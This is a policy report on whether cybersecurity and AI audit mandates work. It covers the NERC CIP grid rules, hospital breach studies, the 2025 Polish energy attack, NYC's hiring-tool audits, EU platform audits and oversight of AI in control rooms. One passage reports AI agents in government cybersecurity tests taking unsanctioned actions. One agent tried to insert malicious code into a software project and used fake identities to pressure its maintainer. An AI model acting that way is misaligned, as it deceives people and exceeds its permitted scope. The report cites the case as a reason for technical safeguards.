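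### Lessons from hospitals

*Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) examines a federal program that encouraged hospitals to adopt electronic health records and protect them. Some hospitals attested, or formally declared, that they met the program's standards. The study matched them with similar hospitals that did not attest and compared how breaches changed in the two groups. If attackers lost interest in hospitals generally, breaches would fall in both groups and the comparison would show no effect.

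Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term but did not improve further the next year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and fell later, perhaps because people needed time to learn the new systems. Attestation was not linked to deliberate breaches by insiders. So even a declaration can come with a real improvement in security.

In *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) tested whether security spending does less good under a mandate. They distinguished investments that hospitals made before any breach from those made in response to one. Their data covered 2,386 US hospitals over five years, as Johnson explains in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* The table shows the effects as hazard ratios, so 0.96 means a failure rate 4 percent lower.

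| Change | Hazard ratio | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| One more unit of proactive investment, no legal mandate | 0.960 | 4.0% lower |
| One more unit of proactive investment, under a mandate | 0.991 | 0.9% lower |
| One more unit of reactive investment, no mandate | 0.998 | No clear change |
| The mandate itself, before any investment | 0.212 | 79% lower |

The figures come from a version of the analysis that used 3,982 observations and in which Kwon and Johnson valued each hospital's security controls in dollars. The second row is the first ratio multiplied by 1.032, their estimate of how much a mandate weakens proactive investment.

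Kwon and Johnson concluded that voluntary investments have more impact than involuntary ones, which supports the complaint that mandates distract from security. But the last row is evidence against that complaint. A mandate could reduce failures overall while making each additional dollar less useful. Neither estimate is precise. The weakening effect is slightly less than two standard errors from zero, and the standard error on the 79 percent implies a range of roughly 23 to 94 percent. Hospitals under a mandate may also have differed from the others in ways the model did not account for.

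The benefit of a mandate may depend on how good an organization's security already is. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) used data from 243 hospitals and found that compliance significantly improved actual security where security operations were immature but had no effect on it where they were mature. The hospitals rated their own compliance, so some may have overrated it.

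*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) comes closest to measuring checkbox compliance. It covers more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013, and separates "substantive" adopters, which build a practice into their daily work, from "symbolic" ones, which adopt it mainly for appearances. A symbolic adopter might buy a system and never train its staff to use it. Over time, security spending reduced breaches only among the substantive adopters.

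Angst and colleagues could not directly observe which hospitals were symbolic adopters. They inferred it from how each hospital's likelihood of a breach changed over the years and from characteristics such as size and ownership. A hospital with sincere staff and a bad run of breaches could therefore end up in the symbolic group, so the method itself partly produces the finding.

The symbolic adopters tended to be smaller and to belong to smaller health systems. If small organizations also tend to have immature security, a mandate could help most at the organizations most tempted to fake compliance. A regulator would then improve security more by inspecting small companies than by adding requirements for large ones.

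The sizes of these effects shouldn't be applied to the grid, because most hospital breaches expose records, while the main fear for the grid is sabotage. A thief who finds one hospital well protected can try another, but a state that wants to disable a particular power plant may keep trying for months. Utilities are more likely to resemble hospitals in how they respond to a mandate, because they also vary in skill and have to divide their staff's time between improving security and proving compliance.

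### The attack on Polish energy sites

On December 29, 2025, attackers damaged equipment at about 30 Polish wind and solar farms and tried to destroy data at a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. In July 2026, the UK and the European Union blamed Russia's Federal Security Service, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB* (2026). The farms kept generating power but lost contact with the local grid operators. CERT Polska, the national team that investigated, found that losing all the farms at once would not have destabilized the Polish grid (*Energy Sector Incident Report*).

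Every farm had a remote-access device that anyone on the internet could reach and that didn't require a second credential. Once inside, the attackers used factory-set passwords to log in to several kinds of equipment. They loaded corrupted software onto some controllers and deleted the files on others.

Some farms had control computers from the same supplier with a default administrator password, which the attackers used to log in and destroy data. Where the computer had a different password, the attackers tried to break in and failed, and the computer survived. This comparison is close to a natural experiment, although few computers had a different password and the farms may have differed in other ways. It is still direct evidence that changing default passwords, one of CIP's most basic requirements, can stop a capable attacker from damaging a machine.

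At the large heating plant, the intruders had obtained privileged accounts months earlier and used them to send destructive software to computers across the network. Security software on those computers detected and blocked it. Like the farms, the plant had not required a second credential for remote access, so its extra protection was mainly against intruders who were already inside.

A second, smaller heating plant fared worse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attackers' route from a wind farm, through its cellular router, into a private network run by the local grid operator. From there, the attackers reached a controller at the plant that still had its default password, and they shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. The plant's staff restored the equipment from backups, and customers lost neither heat nor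 power.

The grid operator required communication with the wind farm's controller to use a serial protocol, an older type of connection that limits what an intruder can do, and the farm had complied. The attackers used the router's administrative interface, which no requirement covered. The company that installed the router had even changed its default password. An auditor would have found a real control and accurate records, but the network let any connected device contact any other.

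It's hard to say how North American sites would have done against the same attack. The CIP requirement to change default passwords covers high- and medium-impact systems, and most wind and solar farms are too small for either rating. Dragos, a security firm that helped respond to the attack, says in *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* that many small energy sites fall below regulatory thresholds and spend little on security. The attack shows how poorly protected some small sites are, but it didn't test a control center that follows all the CIP rules. In November 2026, Poland's energy ministry recommended that grid operators write cybersecurity requirements into their agreements with renewable producers, according to *Poland pushes for cybersecurity requirements for renewables grid connections* (2026).

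### Strict rules, light rules and none

North America's best-known cyber disruption of grid operations also involved lightly regulated sites. On March 5, 2019, somebody exploited a known flaw in the firewalls of a company that ran wind and solar plants in the western United States. The firewalls kept restarting over about ten hours, and each time the control center lost contact with some of the plants for up to five minutes, though the plants kept running. A software fix already existed, but the sites were low impact, so the 35-day patch review did not apply to them.

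This is what one would expect if the stricter rules worked, but one incident isn't enough to establish that they did. Low-impact sites far outnumber high-impact ones, so attackers who picked targets at random would mostly hit low-impact sites even if the rules did nothing. A useful comparison would need the number of incidents per site at each impact rating, including failed attempts.

Comparing electricity with water has a different problem. *An Improvised Patchwork* (Atkins and Lawson, 2021) describes how US regulation varies across infrastructure sectors, and water companies have no equivalent of CIP. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The controller was online and probably still had its default password. In May 2024, the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that over 70 percent of the water systems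 it had recently inspected violated basic federal requirements, and that some had not changed their default passwords.

A large power company would have violated CIP by leaving such a password on an important system. But many water systems serve small towns and have almost no security staff, so they might be less secure than power companies even if both sectors had the same rules. A fairer comparison would match water systems with small power companies, most of which are exempt from the strictest CIP requirements.

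### Which controls FERC's auditors found

Audits can show whether required controls exist at the companies the rules cover. In 2025, FERC's own auditors went beyond documents by watching staff demonstrate procedures, inspecting sites and observing how protected computers functioned. FERC reported that most of the companies' security processes and procedures met the requirements, although possible violations and security risks remained.

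Several of the problems arose when companies outsourced work. One company paid a contractor to check that its firewall rules were current and necessary. The contractor didn't finish the job, the company didn't check, and the firewall kept allowing unnecessary connections. Another company relied on a vendor to test its door-access system every 24 months, and the vendor missed the deadline. A third outsourced most of its compliance program without checking whether the contractor carried it out. In each case, the company could have shown an auditor a contract for the work.

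FERC's 2025 report also lists the lessons from its earlier audits. The table groups some of the subjects that recur.

| Subject | Years in which FERC staff raised it |
|---|---|
| Identifying systems and rating their impact | 2017, 2019, 2020, 2021, 2023, 2024, 2025 |
| Oversight of contractors and vendors | 2017, 2019, 2020, 2022, 2023, 2025 |
| Firewalls that allow unnecessary connections | 2017, 2019, 2023, 2025 |
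| Protecting sensitive information about systems | 2017, 2020, 2021, 2024 |
| Procedures that differ from what staff do | 2017, 2020, 2021 |
| Equipment that its maker no longer supports | 2018, 2022 |

Some of the lessons barely changed. In 2017, staff told companies to count all the generation they owned when rating their systems, including plants too small to belong to the bulk electric system. In 2025, staff again found companies leaving out small generators.

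The auditors visit only a few companies a year, and usually not the same ones, so a lesson can recur because one company makes a mistake that others have already corrected. Some of the entries are also suggestions for going beyond the rules. The repetition therefore doesn't show that the industry fails to learn. To measure progress, FERC would have to report how many companies it checked for each problem and how many had it.

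The audits are good evidence that the companies FERC visited have most of the required controls. They can't show how many of these controls the companies would have had without the mandates, or whether the controls would stop an attack.

### What people close to the rules concluded

Aaron Clark-Ginsberg and Rebecca Slayton have asked more directly how the standards affected risk. *Regulation and Power Grid Resilience*, from CISAC, the Stanford center that ran their project, describes two opposing views of CIP. In one, the standards made companies more aware of risks and gave them more resources to reduce them. In the other, they are expensive exercises that draw attention and money away from real security. The project, funded by the Department of Homeland Security, used interviews and a survey of technical experts, compliance officers and regulators from inside and outside the United States.

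Clark-Ginsberg (2019) concluded in *Regulating Complex Critical Infrastructure Risks* that the standards lowered many of the grid's cybersecurity risks, left others in place and may sometimes have increased risk. Risk could increase if, for example, an owner withdrew a black-start plant to escape the rules.

This is more informative than a satisfaction survey because the researchers looked for harm as well as benefit, but it rests on the judgment of volunteers. The questions were very general to protect security, so the answers could hardly establish whether a particular control had stopped an intruder. The practitioners in Sahin and colleagues' later study all credited CIP with a baseline of security, but they were also giving their opinions. Ladendorff, whose dissertation *Effect of NERC CIP Standards on BES Reliability* also relied on interviews, noted that there was little scholarly or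 professional literature to confirm assumptions about the standards' effect on reliability.

Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg also studied where expertise in grid security comes from. Regulators often depend on the industry for technical knowledge, which leads critics to suspect "regulatory capture", in which rules serve the companies instead of the public. *Beyond regulatory capture* argues that studies of capture wrongly treat expertise as something that exists before the politics begins. It uses the history of CIP to argue that people develop expertise partly by making and disputing rules.

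If they are right, CIP may have helped create a profession that understands both computer security and power equipment. Some of its members probably also work for companies that the strict rules don't cover, so comparing covered and uncovered companies would miss part of the benefit. But most of the people qualified to judge CIP would then have built their careers on it, so their praise should be treated with some caution.

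### Why a record without blackouts proves little

No publicly known cyberattack has caused a blackout on the North American bulk grid. This was also true before anyone had to comply with CIP, so the record doesn't show an improvement.

Even if the rules had cut the danger in half, the absence of blackouts would be weak evidence of it. Suppose that without the rules, attackers would cause a blackout once every 20 years on average, and that the rules reduce this to once every 40 years. If attacks are independent of one another, the chance of getting through the 17 years since audits began without a blackout is

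e^(−17/20) ≈ 0.43 without the rules, and

e^(−17/40) ≈ 0.65 with them.

A record with no blackouts is therefore only about one and a half times as likely if the rules work as if they don't. That ratio would reach ten to one only after about 92 years without a blackout.

The number of blackouts also depends on what attackers want. Hackers cut off power in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, but a government able to do the same in North America may be holding back for fear of retaliation. Inkstick's *Reframing the debate on cybersecurity regulations* describes the United States as "relatively very lucky so far". If an adversary changed its mind, attacks could rise sharply even if the defenses stayed the same.

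Smaller incidents would provide more data, but companies don't always recognize or report them. In 2023, FERC staff had to remind companies to report attempted compromises as well as successful ones. The smaller Polish heating plant first blamed its turbine shutdown on contractors doing maintenance there, and reported it only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day; otherwise, the attack would have been recorded as an engineer's mistake. It took CERT Polska more than three months to work out what had happened.

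### A floor, a distraction or an unknown

The evidence best supports the view that CIP created a real minimum level of security at the sites it regulates strictly, but required more paperwork than that minimum needed. Auditors mostly find the required controls in place, and the Polish attack showed that at least one of them matters. The hospital studies make it plausible that mandates help organizations that were doing little about security before.

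The complaint that compliance distracts from security is stronger for companies that already had good security. In the 2013 hospital study, compliance did not help mature organizations. The engineers who spend the most time on evidence may also be those best able to find new weaknesses, so a rule that helps other utilities could hold these companies back. Alrich, in *How can we effectively regulate grid security?*, accepts that CIP made the grid much more secure but warns that people may come to see it as doing more harm than good.

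Nobody can yet say how large either effect is, or whether the security was worth the cost. The Atlantic Council notes that the federal government lacks the data to decide where to strengthen industrial control systems first. Direct tests of equipment would help most, because the results would differ depending on which of the competing views is right.

| If CIP mainly provides | Compared with similar sites outside the strict rules, covered sites should |
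|---|---|
| A floor | Resist basic attacks better, especially at companies with weak security |
| A distraction | Do better on required controls and worse on others |
| Paperwork | Do about equally well on both |

A regulator could use CIP's thresholds to find similar sites that follow different rules. A control center that runs 1,600 MW of generation must follow the medium-impact rules, while one that runs 1,400 MW may be much like it but has far lighter duties. The regulator could hire one team to test both groups in the same way, on backup equipment where necessary. There may be few control centers near the 1,500 MW threshold, however. Some companies may also have stayed below it on purpose, so the regulator would first need to check whether an unusual number sit just under it.

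The companies could also record how many hours their staff spend operating controls and how many they spend proving that they did. If covered sites did worse on optional protections and also spent the most time on proof, that would support the claim that compliance work distracts staff from security. NERC could keep each site's results confidential and publish only the totals and the number of sites tested.

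The new rules for low-impact sites offer another chance to measure a mandate's effect. Testers could examine a random sample of these sites before the rules take effect and again a year or two later, and compare them with small sites that the rules don't cover. Ontario will not enforce the requirements until July 2029, so there is still time to take the first measurements. But they will be less useful the longer they are delayed, because companies may already be buying equipment to comply.

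## What happened when AI audits were required by law

Two laws already require independent audits of AI systems, though neither covers infrastructure. New York City's law covers hiring software, and the European Union's Digital Services Act covers large online platforms. Companies must publish the results, so researchers have been able to examine the audits, which they can't do with CIP audits.

### A bias audit with no pass mark

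The New York City Council passed *Local Law 144 of 2021* in November 2021, and enforcement began on July 5, 2023. Under the law, employers may use an "automated employment decision tool", such as software that scores or ranks applicants, only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

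The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. For each group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the share of applicants that the tool advances by the same share for the most successful group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

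US employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no limit, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing that figure, though it might then face a lawsuit under other laws. The city relied on publicity to make applicants wary of biased tools and employers keen to buy better ones.

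### Employers decide whether the law applies

New York City's rules require an audit of a hiring tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Two employers could therefore run the same model on the same applicants, and only the one that gave the score more weight would need an audit. Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives the score.

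For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for the required documents in the fall of 2023 as job seekers might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Among the 267 with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The students found no audit for about 95 percent of the employers, but a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Some employers may not use such a tool, or may have decided that their tool falls outside the rules. Others may have posted an audit that the students missed, never heard of the law, or hidden a bad result. Researchers can count the employers that show they comply, but they can't tell how many of the others are violating the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

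Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer in the study had posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered. The sample was largely companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results might differ for warehouse or restaurant jobs.

NERC faced a similar puzzle with utilities that declared no critical assets in 2008, but it had a register of companies and could ask them to explain. New York has no list of employers that use hiring tools.

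Some employers stopped using AI hiring tools even though nobody was enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Dropping the tools removes any bias they introduced, but it may not reduce discrimination, because the law requires no figures on the human recruiters who take over.

Wright and colleagues recommend covering any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, regardless of how employers say they use the result. This test would be similar to FERC's new definition of a transmission control center, which depends on what the owner can control.

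### What the published audits measured

Only nine of the impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. There is reason to suspect that employers published selectively, although the tools may have been fair. In a companion study, auditors said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report that showed low ratios for two groups.

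Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published by early November 2024 and found that 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two studies' results differ partly because they counted different things. Each audit reports many ratios, so a few low ones can be spread across a large share of the audits.

A high ratio can also be misleading if the auditor doesn't know who the applicants were. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose a tool advances half of the men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the ratio for women would be

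(45/150) / 0.50 = 0.6.

If the tool advanced all 50, it would be

(95/150) / 0.50 ≈ 1.27.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated this range for the audits that disclosed how much data was missing. Under their deliberately extreme assumptions, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28 percent when they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of races and sexes as the others.

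The audit data sometimes had little to do with the employer's hiring. The city lets companies pool records from different users of the same tool, so an audit may include few or none of the employer's own applicants. Auditors may also use artificial "test data" if real records are scarce, and 16 percent of the audit reports relied on it. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores favor no group on average, so such an audit could not have detected bias in the tool, but the employer would still have had a complete report to post.

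Even a correct calculation on real data can hide bias by averaging across different jobs. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, describes a Stanford study of 4 million applications for 1,700 positions, all screened by one vendor. The researchers examined each position separately and found that 26 percent of Black applicants and 15 percent of Asian applicants had applied for at least one position where the tool's results for their group violated the four-fifths rule.

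Suppose a tool advances 60 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 40 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white applicants for finance jobs. Overall, it advances 100 of 200 applicants in each group, so the ratio of their selection rates is a perfect 1. For finance jobs alone, the ratio for Black applicants is 40/60, or about 0.67. An infrastructure rule that required only a good average across all of a company's sites could hide poor results at individual sites in the same way.

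### Auditors without guaranteed access

The employer chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor is not allowed to have a financial stake in the employer or the result, but auditors who want repeat business still have a reason to be lenient. Gerchick and colleagues found one firm that declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, and none of its published audits recorded a failure. Employers may have chosen not to publish failed audits, so this doesn't prove the firm was lenient.

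Even an honest auditor may not see enough to judge a tool. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules mostly leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their tools from vendors, which hold the model and its training data. The city regulates the employers but not vendors based elsewhere, so even under stricter independence rules an auditor may depend on the vendor's voluntary cooperation.

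### A regulator that waited for complaints

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The review covered the first two years of enforcement, from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, although rejected applicants often can't tell whether software was involved. It received two, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company.

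People who tried to complain could easily have failed. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 percent never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations involving the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

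It had also taken the 32 names from lists, compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union, of companies that had published audits, so a company that published nothing was less likely to be reviewed than one that published a flawed audit.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of an eleventh. It will consult technical experts more and ask employers to demonstrate their tools, among other changes. It declined to set up a process for finding violators that no one had complained about. The Comptroller thought the law allowed such a process, but Wright and colleagues had concluded that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively.

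In 2026 the department got a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, along with more money, more staff and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities. In the fall, Levine presented an AI strategy that emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

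Better enforcement could fix the lost complaints and careless reviews. It would do less about the scope and the metric, because the rules set both. Even a well-funded inspector would have to accept an audit that reported a ratio of 0.5, as long as the employer published it on time.

### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU designed its audits very differently. They apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission decides which services qualify.

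| Design choice | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the law covers | The employer | The European Commission |
| What the auditor assesses | Differences between groups | Compliance with the Act's duties |
| Who hires the auditor | The employer | The platform |
| What the auditor may inspect | Not specified | All relevant data and premises |
| After a bad result | No duty to change the tool | The platform must respond within a month |
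| Maximum fine | $1,500 per violation per day | 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover |

The audits are annual and must give "a reasonable level of assurance", according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024). NERC's audit manual has much the same aim. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) explains that the auditor's opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform may reject a recommendation but must give its reasons. An auditor who couldn't examine something or reach an opinion must explain why.

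The Commission's detailed rules make the overall opinion negative if the platform fails even one duty. The number of negative opinions is therefore a poor measure of how well platforms comply, since one lapse and a dozen serious failures lead to the same opinion. The conclusions on individual duties are more informative.

Auditors with broad access don't necessarily test how a system behaves. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines four of the first audit reports, published in late 2024, including EY's on Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's on TikTok. It proposes strengthening compliance through algorithmic auditing, which tests what a platform's software does.

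One duty it considers is to offer users a feed that isn't based on profiling them. An auditor could confirm from a screenshot and a design document that the option exists. A better test would be to switch off profiling on two accounts with very different viewing histories and compare their feeds. If one account still got mostly football and the other mostly cooking, the auditor would have good reason to suspect that the switch didn't work.

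The Act has stricter independence rules than New York's law. A platform can't hire a firm that sold it related non-audit services in the previous 12 months or keep the same auditor for more than ten years in a row, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the platform still chooses the firm, and one firm may audit several large platforms. EY's clients included Pinterest as well as Facebook and Instagram. Losing any of these clients would be costly, so the firm has a reason to avoid offending them.

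The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, €120 million against the social network X. It had opened the investigation two years earlier, before any platform had published an audit, so the published audits did not prompt the case. Two of the violations were misleading verification badges and a poor public archive of advertisements, both of which outsiders could examine for themselves. The audits may have led other platforms to fix problems without a fine, but this is hard to confirm because the platforms write their own reports on what they changed.

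### How far the comparison with the grid goes

A biased hiring tool harms many people one at a time, and its bias can be measured across millions of applications. Dangerous failures of grid equipment are rare, so there would seldom be enough of them to calculate a similar statistic. But an inspector can test directly whether a safety cutoff works, while no single test can show that a hiring tool is fair.

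Power companies also face more capable auditors. New York's department handles issues ranging from subscription fees to workers' rights, while the Regional Entities specialize in the grid and can inspect a utility's records and sites. The city's failure to enforce its law is therefore weak evidence that a grid regulator would fail to enforce an AI rule.

The scope and metric problems are more likely to recur in critical infrastructure because they come from the wording of the rule. CIP had its own scope problem even though it had specialist auditors. A utility could also choose its test data as freely as New York's employers did, unless the rule specified what the data must represent.

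### Requiring a person to check the AI

Many AI rules, including the EU's AI Act, rely on human oversight. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and argues that people often can't do the checking the policies assign to them. It also warns that requiring oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable and shift the blame for its mistakes to the person told to supervise it.

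Under Local Law 144, an employer can avoid the audit by giving human judgment more weight than the software's score. This assumes that the human would notice a bad score, but nobody checks whether that is true.

Some of the evidence comes from *Disparate Interactions* (2019), which reports experiments by Green and Yiling Chen. Participants recruited online predicted whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again if released before trial. Even with an algorithm's advice, their predictions were less accurate than the algorithm's own. They also couldn't judge how accurate the algorithm was, which is what an overseer most needs to know.

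These participants weren't judges, and professionals sometimes do better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline whose software had displayed some incorrect risk scores because of a technical fault. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They could check the score against the caller's account and the family's records. A grid operator is in a similar position only if they have independent information, such as a pressure or voltage reading, as well as the AI's recommendation.

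In a broader review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Human review may therefore add less to average accuracy as AI improves.

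However, average accuracy is only part of what matters for a safety check. A reviewer who delays 50 good recommendations a year might still be worth having if they stop the one that would have blacked out a city. But a signature on an approval form doesn't show that the reviewer would catch that recommendation.

Green proposes that before using an algorithm for a decision, an organization should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review both. Critics could reasonably object that experiments are slow and that a result from one model may not hold after an update. But updates are a reason to repeat the tests, and they are equally a problem for a rule that assumes the oversight works without testing it.

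## Applying the record to an AI control

A utility might use an AI system to recommend switching actions in its control room. Operators open and close circuit breakers and other switches for reasons such as taking a line out of service for repairs or routing power around a fault. A wrong step can overload another line, cut off customers or energize a line that a crew is working on. A regulator would probably want an operator to approve each recommendation before anyone carries it out.

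NERC and FERC have years of experience writing, auditing and enforcing duties like this one. But the CIP rules are mostly based on the assumptions that equipment stays the same until the utility changes it and that somebody can explain a past decision. Either assumption could be wrong for AI.

### Changes that bypass the utility

If a vendor runs the switching model on its own servers and replaces it overnight, the utility's CIP-010 configuration baseline stays the same, but the operator may see different recommendations in the morning. Keirsten Brager describes this gap in Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*. An employee might also connect the tool to a new data source without filing a change request. The next version of CIP-010 may not help much, because it covers changes to how security controls behave, and switching advice isn't a security control.

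A utility could detect many of these changes by replaying past situations. For example, it could give 300 old switching problems to both the current model and the new one. If all 300 recommendations match, the utility can be 95 percent confident that the models differ in at most about 1 percent (3/300) of similar situations. If 12 differ, engineers can examine those 12. The utility needs access to both versions, and it would learn little about situations unlike those in the set, such as severe storm damage.

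A tool's permissions can also grow after the utility approves it. Suppose the switching tool could only read grid data at first. A year later, the vendor adds a feature that drafts switching orders, and an administrator lets the tool's account submit them. The approval form still describes the tool as read-only. FERC's 2026 audits found that utilities differed in how they handled AI tools' access. Ampyx Cyber recommends that utilities keep a before-and-after list of permissions, along with the results of access tests. The tests are better evidence than the list. An engineer can log in to a test system with the tool's account and check that an attempt to open a breaker fails.

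Recent incidents outside the power industry show why a written limit isn't enough. In August 2026, according to Brager, the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cybersecurity tests. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to pressure the person in charge. A human reviewer rejected the code. The tests involved hacking tasks, so the rate doesn't apply to a switching tool. Still, a utility shouldn't rely on an instruction where it could use a technical block.

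### When nobody can recover the AI's reason

An auditor can ask an operator why they opened a breaker and expect an answer, or at least a note in a log, but an AI model may leave no explanation or record of its reasons. Eric Swidey, whose company sells AI decision-making frameworks to regulated businesses, warned in Utility Dive that this will cause trouble under CIP-015, the standard on monitoring traffic inside networks. In his hypothetical example, a monitoring system flags 10,000 events a day, and an AI tool reduces them to 500 alerts. Years later, an auditor asks why the tool dismissed one of the other 9,500. By then the vendor may have retrained the model several times, and the version that made the decision may no longer exist.

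Many products can generate explanations after a decision, but Swidey regards these as rationalizations and expects auditors to treat them like backdated access logs. Swidey wants the tool to record its inputs, decision logic and output at the time of each decision, in a form that nobody can alter later. Swidey has a commercial interest in this advice and gives no example of an auditor citing a utility for an unexplained AI decision. Unexplained decisions are a real problem, though, and CISA has also warned that they can complicate audits.

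A full record of a large model's calculations would be of little use to an auditor, because nobody could work out the reason for a decision from so many numbers. It would be more practical to save the inputs, the model version, the output and all the settings needed to reproduce it, since some models give varying answers to the same question. Somebody could then run the decision again, but only if the vendor keeps old versions of the model.

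For switching, an auditor often doesn't need the AI's reason. An engineer can run the recommended steps in a simulation of the grid as it was that day and see whether they would have overloaded a line. The reason matters when a recommendation turns out to be wrong, because the utility then has to work out which other recommendations have the same flaw.

The dismissed alerts are harder to check this way. If analysts reviewed a random 300 of the 9,500 and found no real attacks, they could conclude that real attacks probably made up less than 1 percent of the total, but that could still be nearly 95 a day. They would learn more by planting simulated attacks in the traffic and counting how many the tool dismissed.

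An explanation can still help the operator decide. If the AI's explanation for choosing a route is that a certain line is in service, an operator who knows the line is out can catch the mistake. But a fluent explanation could also make a bad recommendation more convincing. The utility can find out which effect is stronger by testing its operators with and without explanations.

### Ten doublings in one rulemaking

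The latest revision of the substation security rule took almost three years to get from a drafting team to FERC's approval, according to Ampyx Cyber. AI models can change a great deal in that time.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double ten times during a three-year rulemaking, growing about 1,000-fold. METR (2026) had published slower estimates in January, and the table shows how much the result depends on which estimate is used.

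| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | About 1,000 times |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | About 330 times |
| January 2026, whole trend | 197 days | About 48 times |

The trend seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. The horizons were less certain. Even if the doubling time were 10 percent longer than 3.6 months, the horizons would grow by about 550 times in three years.

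The implications for a control room are less clear because METR's tasks are largely software tasks. Models do less well on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Equal multiples of task length also aren't equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 26 AI models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

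Performance at work may also lag behind the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with those that OpenAI and Google reported for their internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the reported ones. So a utility shouldn't expect switching advice to become 1,000 times better while a regulator drafts a rule.

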